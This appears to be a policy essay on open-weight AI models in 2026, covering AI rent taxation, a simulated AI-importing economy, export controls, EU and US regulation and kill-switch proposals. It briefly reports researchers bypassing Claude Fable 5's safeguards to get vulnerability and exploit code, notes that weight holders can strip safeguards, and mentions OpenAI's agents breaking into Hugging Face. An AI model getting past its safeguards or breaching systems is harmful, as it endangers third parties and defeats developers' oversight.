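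Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a much larger version in June 2026. His bill would take 50% of the largest AI companies and give the fund seats on their boards. Bearer-Friend and Polcz support the bill in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They put the stake at an estimated $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic planned to list their shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars each, so most of that total would have to come from other companies. In their original article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envision a controlling stake. They also conceded that the tax would make investment in AI less attractive and would face legal challenges as an unconstitutional seizure of property.

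Unlike a tax on use, the shares would keep their legal force however customers ran their models. But the United States could not easily make Moonshot issue shares to an American fund, and a company that runs Kimi for its own staff would have no AI business for the fund to own a share of. The fund would also carry the same risk as any other investor. If the insurer in the earlier example replaced Claude with a model on its own servers, the public's shares in Anthropic would lose value.

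## If open models shrink AI profits, who gains and who loses tax revenue?

Open models affect tax revenue in two ways that people often confuse. They let some AI use escape a tax, as when a firm runs Kimi on its own server and nobody counts the tokens. They also reduce taxable profit, because they limit what closed developers can charge. A government can sometimes address the first problem with better records or a different tax base, but enforcement cannot recover tax on profit that developers no longer make.

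When closed developers lose revenue to open models, their customers keep the money, and another government may be able to tax it. Countries that buy AI from abroad therefore tend to gain tax revenue from open models, while the developers' home country tends to lose it.

### Where the saved money goes

Suppose a closed developer charges an insurer $100 for work that costs $40 to supply, and an open model brings the price down to $40. The insurer keeps the $60 that had been the developer's economic rent. Suppose also that taxes take a third of what employers spend on wages and a fifth of company profits.

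The government collects $20 if the insurer spends the $60 on higher wages and $12 if it keeps the money as profit. If competition forces the insurer to cut premiums, its customers have $60 more to spend on other things. Their total spending stays the same, so sales taxes may not rise. The government still gains if customers spend the money at domestic businesses that then earn more and pay more wages, but it may gain nothing if they spend it on imports.

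A public hospital that saves $60 pays no extra tax, but the whole saving belongs to the public budget.

### A simulated country that imports AI

A government could also try to tax the rent while it lasts. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) compares ways of doing this in a computer model of a country whose AI belongs to a foreign company. The model is meant to represent Britain, with an American or Chinese company owning the AI.

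The model contains 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment one of them makes is received by another, so money cannot appear or vanish. Businesses use robots alongside routine workers, and AI alongside office and professional workers. Over 600 periods, robots and AI take over most of both groups' tasks. Competition pushes the ordinary return on robots and servers towards zero, but the AI's owner keeps charging a markup, which is the rent.

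Wossnig assumes this rent is a quarter of the value that AI and the people working with it produce, which comes to about 13% of the country's output. He based that share on studies of markups across American industry, since the leading AI companies still lose money. It is meant to describe a mature market, and he considers it conservative. If the owner's pricing power grew as automation spread, the rent would reach about a quarter of output.

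The foreign company collects the rent as a licence fee from its local operation. The fee is a business cost, so almost no local profit is left for corporate tax. Wossnig then tries three other taxes. The first is a tax on income from robots. The second works like a digital services tax, which takes a share of large digital companies' revenue in a country regardless of their profit. The third is a withholding tax, which has the payer deduct part of a payment going abroad and send it to its own government.

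| Policy | Revenue from taxes on business and capital, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax only | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

Foreign ownership is high because the figures assume that the AI's owner can spend its rent only inside the country, where it buys up domestic companies. If it instead took all the rent home as goods, its share of the country's capital would fall to zero, but the country would also invest and produce less.

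Wossnig concludes that corporate, robot, compute and token taxes largely miss the rent, but he simulated only the corporate and robot taxes. For compute, he tested only moving the servers abroad, which did not change how much his preferred taxes raised. His model does not include tokens. His objection that tokens do not measure value applies to a fixed levy per token. Irwin and colleagues instead propose a percentage tax, which is close to the revenue levy he recommends, except that it exempts business use.

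Wossnig's preferred taxes have weaknesses too. The foreign company could book its fees through a subsidiary in a low-tax country. When he assumed this was easier, estimated revenue from the full set of taxes fell from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. Tax treaties also commonly cap withholding tax rates, at levels from the low single digits to the mid-teens in percent. At a 10% rate, the withholding tax in the table would raise about 1.3% of output.

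### Open models in the simulation

The simulation treats open weights as one cause of what Wossnig calls contestability. This is a scale from 0 to 1 for how far competition erodes the markup. As contestability rises towards 1, the rent disappears and foreign ownership falls from 69% towards zero. Workers' share of income barely changes, because part of the former rent goes to the domestic owners of servers. Wossnig sets the level of competition himself, so the simulation cannot show whether high profits would attract more open developers.

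Taxes and competition both reduce foreign ownership, but Wossnig overstates the lost revenue when he says that competition leaves the Treasury "with nothing to tax". His revenue figures count only taxes on business and capital, so they leave out income tax on higher wages. The levy on AI revenue would also keep much of its base. A 10% levy that raises 3.7% of output must apply to sales worth 37% of output, nearly three times the rent. Most of those sales could continue after competition removed the rent, although the tax office would struggle to find the self-hosted part.

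### What an importing country gains

An example, separate from the simulation, shows where the revenue could come from. Suppose a country's companies pay foreign developers $10 billion a year for AI, and open models would do the same work for $4 billion. That 60% saving is slightly below Nagle and Yue's upper estimate of 70%.

A 3% digital services tax on the $10 billion would raise $0.3 billion. If the companies switched to open models, they would save $6 billion. Taxing those savings at an average rate of 20% would raise $1.2 billion, four times as much.

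The calculation assumes that every company switches, that they use no more AI than before, and that the savings become taxable income at home. It also leaves out any tax on the remaining $4 billion. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Revenue with open models |
|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion |
| The 3% tax also applies to the $4 billion | $1.32 billion |
| Lower prices lead companies to use 50% more AI | $0.8 billion |
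| Only half of the use switches, and the 3% tax applies to the rest | $0.75 billion |
| Taxes take 10% of the savings | $0.6 billion |
| Taxes take 3% of the savings | $0.18 billion |

The government collects less than the original $0.3 billion only if it taxes the savings at under 5%. That could happen if most of the customers were local branches of multinationals that report their profits elsewhere.

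Raising the tax on closed models to 12% would match the $1.2 billion, and a 30% withholding tax would raise $3 billion if the government could collect it. But the country as a whole would still do better with open models. Even if the developers bore the whole 30% tax, $7 billion a year would go abroad. With open models, at most $4 billion would go abroad, and less if domestic hosts ran them.

Developers may pass the whole tax on to their customers. After Britain introduced a 2% digital services tax in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google added a 2% surcharge to advertising, according to Townhall's *Brussels' Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), a column that opposes such taxes. If AI developers did the same, the country's own companies would pay the $0.3 billion, and the fall in their profits would cost the government $0.06 billion in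 other taxes. Untaxed open models would make it harder for developers to pass the tax on, as they would with a token tax.

### What the developers' country loses

Suppose all the developers in the example are American. They lose $6 billion in revenue after serving costs, which would have gone towards research, training and profit. If all of it had been taxable profit, the United States would lose $1.26 billion in tax revenue at its 21% corporate rate.

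The immediate loss would be much smaller, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet pay federal corporate income tax. The government would first collect less income tax from their employees and from investors selling shares. It would lose corporate tax later, if the companies would otherwise have become very profitable.

When American customers switch to open models, the money mostly moves from one American taxpayer to another. A profitable insurer in Ohio might even pay tax on its savings years before OpenAI would have paid any. The United States therefore mainly risks losing the tax it would have collected on profits from AI exports.

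Open models could also reduce inequality in countries where the AI's owners live, such as the United States. In Wossnig's simulation, the Gini coefficient for wealth, which runs from 0 when everyone owns the same amount to 1 when one person owns everything, was about 0.60 when the owners lived in the country, compared with 0.54 when they were foreign. He did not test competition in the version with domestic owners, but a smaller rent should narrow the difference.

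A public fund that owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion would lose $40 billion if open models cut the company's expected profits by 40% and its share price fell proportionally. The citizens the fund invests for would get some of this back as users of cheaper AI.

A country that imports AI could insure itself against high AI prices by setting up a fund to buy shares in closed developers. The fund would gain if those developers kept an unexpectedly large lead and AI stayed expensive. It would lose if open models caught up, but the country would then pay less for AI. The fund would not recover the rent that investors already expect, because the share price would include it.

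### American retaliation

A country that taxes the rent may face American tariffs. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, president of the European Council, proposed a 3% digital services tax across the European Union. According to Townhall, it would cover online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data, and only companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million of such revenue in the EU. The EU would have to add fees for using AI models to the covered services before the tax could apply to a Claude subscription. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *U.S. Consumer Watchdog Slams Proposed European Digital Services Tax* (2026), a press release from another opponent, puts the expected revenue at about €35 billion over seven years.

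Donald Trump had already threatened in June to put a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that introduced a digital services tax. He said the tariff would apply immediately and override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He made the threat a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*.

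Trump may not have the power to act so quickly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law. His administration has been rebuilding them under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which requires an investigation first. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity that began in March. By late November it had produced only proposals, including tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, and public hearings will not begin until late January.

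Tariff threats have worked even when they would take longer to carry out. Between 2019 and 2021, the United States investigated digital taxes in France, Britain and several other countries under Section 301. It decided on 25% tariffs, then suspended them for negotiations. Wossnig notes that Canada has since repealed its digital tax, India has dropped a similar one and Italy has agreed to reform its own.

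Small states have the most to lose. If the country in the example exports $20 billion of goods a year to the United States, a 15% tariff would come to $3 billion if trade stayed the same. American buyers would pay part of that, but if exporters bore even a tenth, they would lose as much as the $0.3 billion the digital tax raises. The country could threaten tariffs of its own, but its market is too small to worry Washington much.

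If countries introduced a tax together, as Irwin and colleagues suggest, they would first have to agree on it. An EU tax needs the support of every member state. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that France, Spain, Italy and Denmark support a digital tax, while Ireland strongly opposes it and so could block the plan alone. Chapman's *'Tide is turning'* summarises a Politico report that European governments have become less afraid of a clash since the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections, although Washington plans further investigations, including one into "digital discrimination".

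A government can support open models without putting a new tax on American companies, so Wossnig sees competition as a way to keep more of the gains from AI without provoking retaliation. The government would collect no revenue from the rent, but the example suggests that ordinary taxes can make up some of the loss by collecting part of what customers save.

### Can cheap AI replace redistribution?

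Open models can move money from AI companies' shareholders to users without the taxes and payments that governments usually use to redistribute it. This works well for someone who uses AI and still has an income. If a self-employed designer's yearly AI bill falls from $2,400 to $400, she keeps $2,000 without applying for anything. Her customers may gain too, if competition makes her lower her prices.

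Open models help the businesses that use them much more than the people whose jobs AI replaces. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that open models could help reduce global inequality, but warns that AI threatens the jobs of call-centre staff and programmers in low-income countries. Both could happen at once. A call-centre owner in Manila would keep more money by running an open model than by paying an American developer, but the staff could still lose their jobs. The centre's foreign client could also download the same model and end the contract.

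If a bookkeeper who costs her employer $40,000 a year loses her job, free AI might save her the cost of a $240 subscription. Even if everything she bought became 10% cheaper, she would still need 90% of her old income to live as before, and cheap AI does little to lower her rent.

Cheaper AI may also be why she loses the job. If replacing her with a closed model would cost $45,000 a year, including someone to check the work, her employer is better off keeping her at $40,000. If an open model lowers the cost of replacing her to $30,000, the employer can save $10,000 a year by dismissing her.

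The government loses money in this case as well. According to Wossnig, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in rich countries, or roughly $13,300 for the bookkeeper. If she receives $20,000 in benefits and her employer pays $2,000 more in profit tax, the government is about $31,300 worse off that year, ignoring other taxes. In the importing country, about 38,000 such cases would cancel the $1.2 billion gain.

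For most governments, falling wages threaten tax revenue more than falling AI profits do. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites a forecast that the United States will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, compared with $404 billion in corporate taxes. It also cites the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with AI's economic effects, which estimates that job losses could reduce tax revenue in developed countries by 15% in the worst case.

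In Wossnig's simulation, public finances stay healthy during high unemployment only if the government taxes the AI rent to help pay for benefits. If competition from open models eliminates the rent, the government needs to raise that money from the people and companies that gain from cheaper AI. The bookkeeper will get little of the gain unless the government taxes her former employer or its customers and pays some of the money to her.

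## What can a government still control once weights are public?

A government can still regulate the companies that host a published model, the chips it runs on and the businesses that use it, but it cannot withdraw the model. In June 2026 the United States forced two closed models off the market in a day. The same order would have done very little to stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

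### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily and that Dario Amodei refused.

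On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and one other model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

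Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' prompts and the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

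Anthropic also tested other models on the task and says that Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look minor, but if its account is right, the order took away an ability that people could still get by downloading a free model.

### Why the order would fail against a download

The order worked because every request to Fable went through Anthropic or one of its cloud partners. The table traces the same steps for Kimi K2.7, assuming Moonshot cooperated fully.

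| Step | Fable 5 | Downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop access | Anthropic switched the model off | Moonshot could close its own service and delete its files, but the copies would keep working |
| Look for misuse | Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days | Moonshot cannot see what people do on their own machines |
| Fix the problem | Anthropic put a new classifier in front of every request | Moonshot could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it |
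| Restore access | Anthropic switched the model back on for all users | People with a copy would never have lost access |

Users of ordinary open-source software can also ignore updates, but they usually want security fixes because the fixes protect them. Someone who wants a model's help with an attack has no reason to install a version that refuses. An expiry date would not solve this, because users can change the software that checks the date on their own computers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say that open-weight models come with "no undo button". People who hold the weights can also remove or bypass the developer's built-in safeguards.

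American export law makes a similar distinction. It generally does not apply to software and technology already published without restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced closed weights. The rule exempted open weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open model, because restricting those would achieve little when a better model was freely available. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models under control. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

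The US government faced this problem after 1991, when Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. Investigators spent three years considering whether he had broken export law, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then people around the world were using PGP, and convicting Zimmermann could not have stopped them.

### The developer, before release

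A government has the most control before the developer publishes the weights, when it has to deal with only one company. It can then require tests, demand better safeguards or forbid the release.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

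An order would also cover any model made by altering the original weights, and later models trained largely on its output. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act in concert with them, so it would not reach every modified copy in the world.

If the Secretary had issued an order against Ergo, Amazon's open model, the day before its release on 1 December, the weights would have stayed private. If the order had come a day later, Amazon would have had to stop offering Ergo, but a university that had already downloaded it and had no dealings with Amazon could have kept using it. A host that shares its revenue with the developer, as Moonshot wants hosts of Kimi K3 to do, might count as acting in concert with the developer, but a court would have to decide.

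Foreign releases weaken even a government's power to block a model before its weights are public. Blocking Ergo would have withheld little capability from anyone, because Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro four weeks earlier, and that model was closer to the best closed models. An American ban on open releases delays access to new capabilities only when the American model is ahead of every foreign one that people can download. The Chinese government could stop a Chinese release in advance, but the US government would have to persuade it to do so.

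### The site that distributes the weights

The United States could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a model. This would stop people who only use models that are easy to find. It would work best in the first hours after release, before many people had copies.

Others could download the files from Alibaba's ModelScope or copy them from someone who already had them. K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, and a model that runs on a laptop fits on a USB stick. The people a government worries about most, such as skilled criminals and foreign intelligence services, are also the least likely to give up when a model disappears from one website.

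### Hosts

A government can get much closer to the control it had over Anthropic by regulating hosts. Hosts know who their customers are, and they can keep records, filter requests and switch a model off. They probably also handle most of the tokens that open models produce. If Washington wanted to suspend K3, it could order every American host to stop serving it, and many users would lose access the same day.

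Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden weaknesses, so a strict version of this rule might have left only the largest companies, or none, willing to take the risk.

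The Commerce Department also considered using its Entity List, a trade blacklist. A listing would interfere more with a contract between Moonshot and Amazon than with a company that downloads K3 without dealing with Moonshot.

Government orders to hosting companies don't reach foreign hosts or anyone with the hardware to run a model themselves. A bank that already owns eight B300s could move K3 onto them, but a small firm without a server could not, so the order would mostly affect customers with less money.

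### Chips and rented computers

Chip controls can slow the training of new models, and they limit how many people can use a released model at once. They do little to stop people from running a copy on hardware they already have.

The United States tightened these controls on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres outside China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A register of chips, which Irwin and colleagues suggested for tax purposes, could also help with this.

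Cloud companies can help regulators detect the training of a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips for weeks and is hard to hide from the company that owns them. Running a finished model is harder to detect, because a customer who rents one server to run K3 looks much like one who rents it for scientific work, unless the cloud company inspects the software.

Chip controls might even encourage open releases. Moonshot had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3, and publishing the weights let companies with more hardware run it. Moonshot has other reasons to publish, so it is hard to say how much the shortage mattered.

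### Businesses and criminals

Laws on how businesses use AI work equally well for open and closed models. If an insurer wrongly rejects claims from disabled customers, a regulator can examine the decisions, fine the insurer and make it reconsider the claims, even if the insurer ran the model on its own computers. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would stop states from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, but states could still regulate businesses that use AI.

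This approach works best for companies with customers, offices and something to lose. It does little to protect against an anonymous attacker. Hacking and fraud are crimes whatever software the attacker used, but the police have to find the attacker after the harm is done. If the attacker used a closed model, the police may get help from its developer, which can search its records and close the account. They have only the evidence from the victim's systems and any computer they seize if the attacker ran a private copy.

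The lack of records matters less for crimes that leave other evidence. A fraudster has to receive money somewhere, so investigators can follow the payments. A group that uses a model to plan a biological attack might leave no useful evidence until it is too late to stop the attack, which is why rules for such risks concentrate on developers.

### The European exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts models from these requirements if they are released under a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. These developers still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of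 their training data.

Many models that people call open would not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research, limit the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. K3's licence requires large companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot before they sell access, so K3 probably would not qualify. The exemption also does not cover models that people must pay for, including those available only with paid support. A developer that offers a free download and also sells a hosted version can probably keep the exemption.

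The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens:

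6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10^25

Kimi K3 is very likely above the threshold, since Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Apertus, the Swiss public model, is below it, because training 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which for a closed model could have the same effect as the June order. If the model is open, the request could end the developer's own distribution, but the developer could not collect copies already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues report that the voluntary code accompanying the Act encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, because monitoring afterwards is difficult.

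### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Someone who modifies a model can take on the developer's duties under EU rules. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses a third of the computing used to train the original.

An accountancy firm that fine-tunes Kimi on its own files would use a tiny fraction of that. Cursor is over the threshold. Its own training made up 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 and Kimi's original training the other 15%, so Cursor used more than five times as much computing as Kimi's original training did. Under the guidelines, Cursor would count as the developer of Composer in the EU, and it could not claim the open-source exemption because it keeps Composer's weights private.

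The threshold is easy to apply to large companies, but the amount of computing used is a crude measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less than a third of the computing used to train it, so a person who published a version without them might have no duties as its developer. A lower threshold would cover more of these people, but also thousands of harmless firms that fine-tune models for their own work.

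Some developers try to avoid European law by excluding European users, as MiniMax does in the licence for its video model H3. Under the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway takes on the duties of the model's developer. A European business could therefore breach the licence and also become subject to those duties.

### American rules for large developers

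American rules mostly depend on the size of the developer. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Trahan's office describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as closely related laws that the FRONTIER Act would override.

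An earlier draft of the federal bill also used a $500 million threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July instead defines a large developer as one that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

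The change matters for open models because their developers may spend heavily and earn little. The table applies both tests to three hypothetical developers, each with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

| Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Large in California? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $1 billion | $800 million | Yes | No |
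| $100 million | $150 million | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| $10 million | $20 million | $2 billion | No | No |

The third developer could be a start-up that relies on investors' money and gives its models away. Its models may be as dangerous as anyone else's, but neither test would make it follow the rules for large developers. Under the federal bill, those rules include a published safety plan and yearly audits. The start-up would still have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious incidents. The bill also gives releasing the weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that first sold access and published the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, might have to publish a second report.

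The threshold of 10^26 operations may exclude more open models than the revenue test does. By the calculation above, K3 would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. Unless Moonshot used enormous computing power later in training, K3 is probably not a frontier model under American law, even though it came within about three months of the closed frontier. The federal bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build stronger models without reaching it.

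The rules for developers also don't cover hosts or ordinary users. The bill covers foreign commerce, so a Chinese company that sold a large enough model to Americans could owe the same reports as OpenAI. It would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

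### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill aims to make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Anthropic showed in June that it could already do this with a closed model. A developer of open weights can do it only on its own servers. A law that required control over every copy would therefore effectively ban open releases of covered models. A law that applied only to copies the developer controls would allow open releases, but the switch would not reach the copies that other people run.

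California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, but not copies held by others. That was probably the only workable choice for a legislature that wanted to allow open releases, but it means that a kill switch mainly protects against accidents at the developer or its cloud partners and can't stop an agent running on a stranger's server. It would have helped in July, for example, if OpenAI had needed to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

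### Why the White House left out open models

President Trump signed an order in early June asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review before release. Officials showed the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August without publishing it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models and gives the government up to 30 days to review them. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after release.

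The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese open models would not face government testing. The framework leaves out American open models too. The exclusion may not last. The day after the meetings, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September.

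The government lost little by leaving Chinese models out of the framework, because it had no way to get their developers to take part. Companies take part to stay on good terms with Washington, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". Leaving out American open models is harder to defend. Amazon and Meta could submit a model for review as easily as Anthropic can, and review before release matters more when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

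The US government can still test open models after release. CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and anyone with the weights can test a model without asking the developer or letting it see the tests. The government can use the results to warn hosts and buyers and help defenders prepare, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

The separate White House accord has a similar gap. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as participants, but not Amazon or any Chinese developer. Several of the participants, including Meta and OpenAI, have published weights. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

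### What people gain when a government cannot switch a model off

The June order showed why some people want models that no government can withdraw. Legion LegalTech sued because the order had cut off its developers in Canada, and called the harm "existential". Nobody had accused those developers of anything. They could have kept working if they had been running the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 on their own server.

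The government also acted without a public process. It gave Anthropic no written details of its concern, and later that month it got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to customers the White House had vetted. Dean Ball, who wrote much of Trump's AI policy and was about to join OpenAI, said the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". If a government can withdraw a dangerous model in an afternoon, it can also use that power to cut off a newspaper or political group it dislikes.

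Open weights also make censorship harder. A government can tell a closed developer to block a subject, and every user will get the new answers the next day, but it can't do that to downloaded copies. In 2025 the American company Perplexity took DeepSeek's R1 model and trained it further so that it would answer questions that Beijing restricts. Anyone who holds the weights can change how a model behaves, which is also why criminals can remove safeguards.

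Private use has legitimate value too, although the same privacy protects criminals. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. A doctor with patient records or a journalist with a confidential source may not want any outside company to hold their data, even for that purpose.

Outsiders can also inspect open models more thoroughly. A researcher with the weights can study the calculations inside the model and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. With a closed model, the researcher usually sees only the answers, and the developer may change or retire the model before anyone can check the results. Open models also help defend against cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the open model GLM-5.2 helped contain the breach, and Nvidia and its partners cite this as evidence that defenders need open tools.

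Most governments do not control closed models either. When Washington issued its order in June, users in Paris and Tokyo lost access to Fable along with everyone else, and their governments had no say. Open weights let France test a model itself, run it in French data centres and set rules for French hosts. France would give up any hope of having a model shut off worldwide, but in Fable's case Washington held that power.

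## Should governments restrict, permit or pay for open releases?

Governments have good reason to permit most open releases and to pay for some. They have the strongest case for stopping a release when the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they have to act before the weights are public. In the American debate of 2026, however, people argued more about Chinese competition, and many of them had money at stake.

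### The push to restrict Chinese models

In 2025 the Trump administration considered several restrictions on Chinese open models, including a trade blacklist, a security advisory and supply-chain rules. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked them all, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models.

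Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how K3's coding skill, low cost and lack of guardrails alarmed national-security officials. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology through distillation and wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

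The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both planning to go public, had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the report and notes that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open models.

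Opponents of restriction had interests of their own. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the administration saying they relied on Chinese open models because they could not afford frontier prices, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which left American buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere.

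The administration backed down, at least for the time being, and turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), although the American response included limits on government purchases.

The November chip rule may affect Chinese open models more than any of this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, so Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is already late, partly because American developers have become better at blocking distillation. These details come from unnamed sources. Chinese companies may also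 keep some access to overseas computing. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving them can apply for permission, and officials will decide case by case.

### Amodei's alternative to a ban

In a July statement from Anthropic, Dario Amodei said he mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect. But banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals from using them.

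He therefore wants three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt from the tests.

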